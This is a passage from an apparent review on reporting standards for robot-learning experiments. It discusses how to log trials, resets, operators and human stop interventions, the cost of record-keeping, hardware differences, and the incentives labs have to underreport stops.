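Hiding the method's identity from the operator is also harder during training. The operator in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* had to know which method was active. In other set-ups, a script could choose the method without the operator knowing, but the robot's behaviour might soon reveal it.

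Newer guidance comes closer to the sheet. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which examines how general-purpose models adapt to particular robots, offers a checklist that includes robot time, resets, reruns and causes of failure. It also fills in a longer report card for a published model, where adaptation trials, resets, robot time, and counts of stops or interventions had to be marked as not reported. *Physical AI* adds code versions, action interfaces and timing to the items to document. It also warns that trials that share an operator or a set-up can be correlated, so a sheet should name the operator of each run, at least by a code.

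### Cost, differing hardware and incentives

Record-keeping takes time that a small lab may not have, but software can do much of it. With *RoboFACTS* (2026), a researcher declares in advance what each trial must record, and the program rejects trials that fail its checks. In the developers' own lab, the share of recordings with complete records rose from 6.3 to 86.2 per cent with the software. They have not yet studied its use in a second lab. Detailed logging is possible on a large scale too. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the outcomes of 9,834 episodes on 96 robots, along with the time, type and location of 30 faults.

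Software cannot detect why a person pressed the stop button. Two buttons, one for danger and one for a stuck robot, would probably be enough to record the reason.

The sheet does not require extra training runs, which are the slow part of a robot experiment. It only requires papers to disclose how many they used. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* does this, reporting one run per task and method because each took hours. Good records can even save robot time. The ledger in *Practice Is Not Free* lets its authors try a new stopping rule on old logs before they run it on the robot.

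Differences in hardware are harder to deal with. Two of the three studies at the start of this section used Franka arms, but one counted exits from a box and the other tipped cans. Raw logs would let a lab apply the same joint-speed limit to the data from both arms, but the tasks would still differ. The sheet would at least show readers which comparisons to avoid and give a lab with a similar robot enough detail to repeat the experiment. The race-car studies show the benefit of reusing a set-up, but both came from ETH Zurich and shared several authors, so they don't test whether an unrelated lab could reuse one.

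Incentives are the biggest obstacle to reporting interventions. A lab that discloses 30 human stops looks worse than one that reports nothing, and voluntary guidance may not change that quickly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that reporting had improved only a little. Reviewers and benchmark organisers could change the incentive by refusing to rank any method whose entry for interventions is blank. Some labs might then underreport stops, but wiring the stop button into the robot's log would make that harder, because each stop would appear in the same file as the forces and joint readings.
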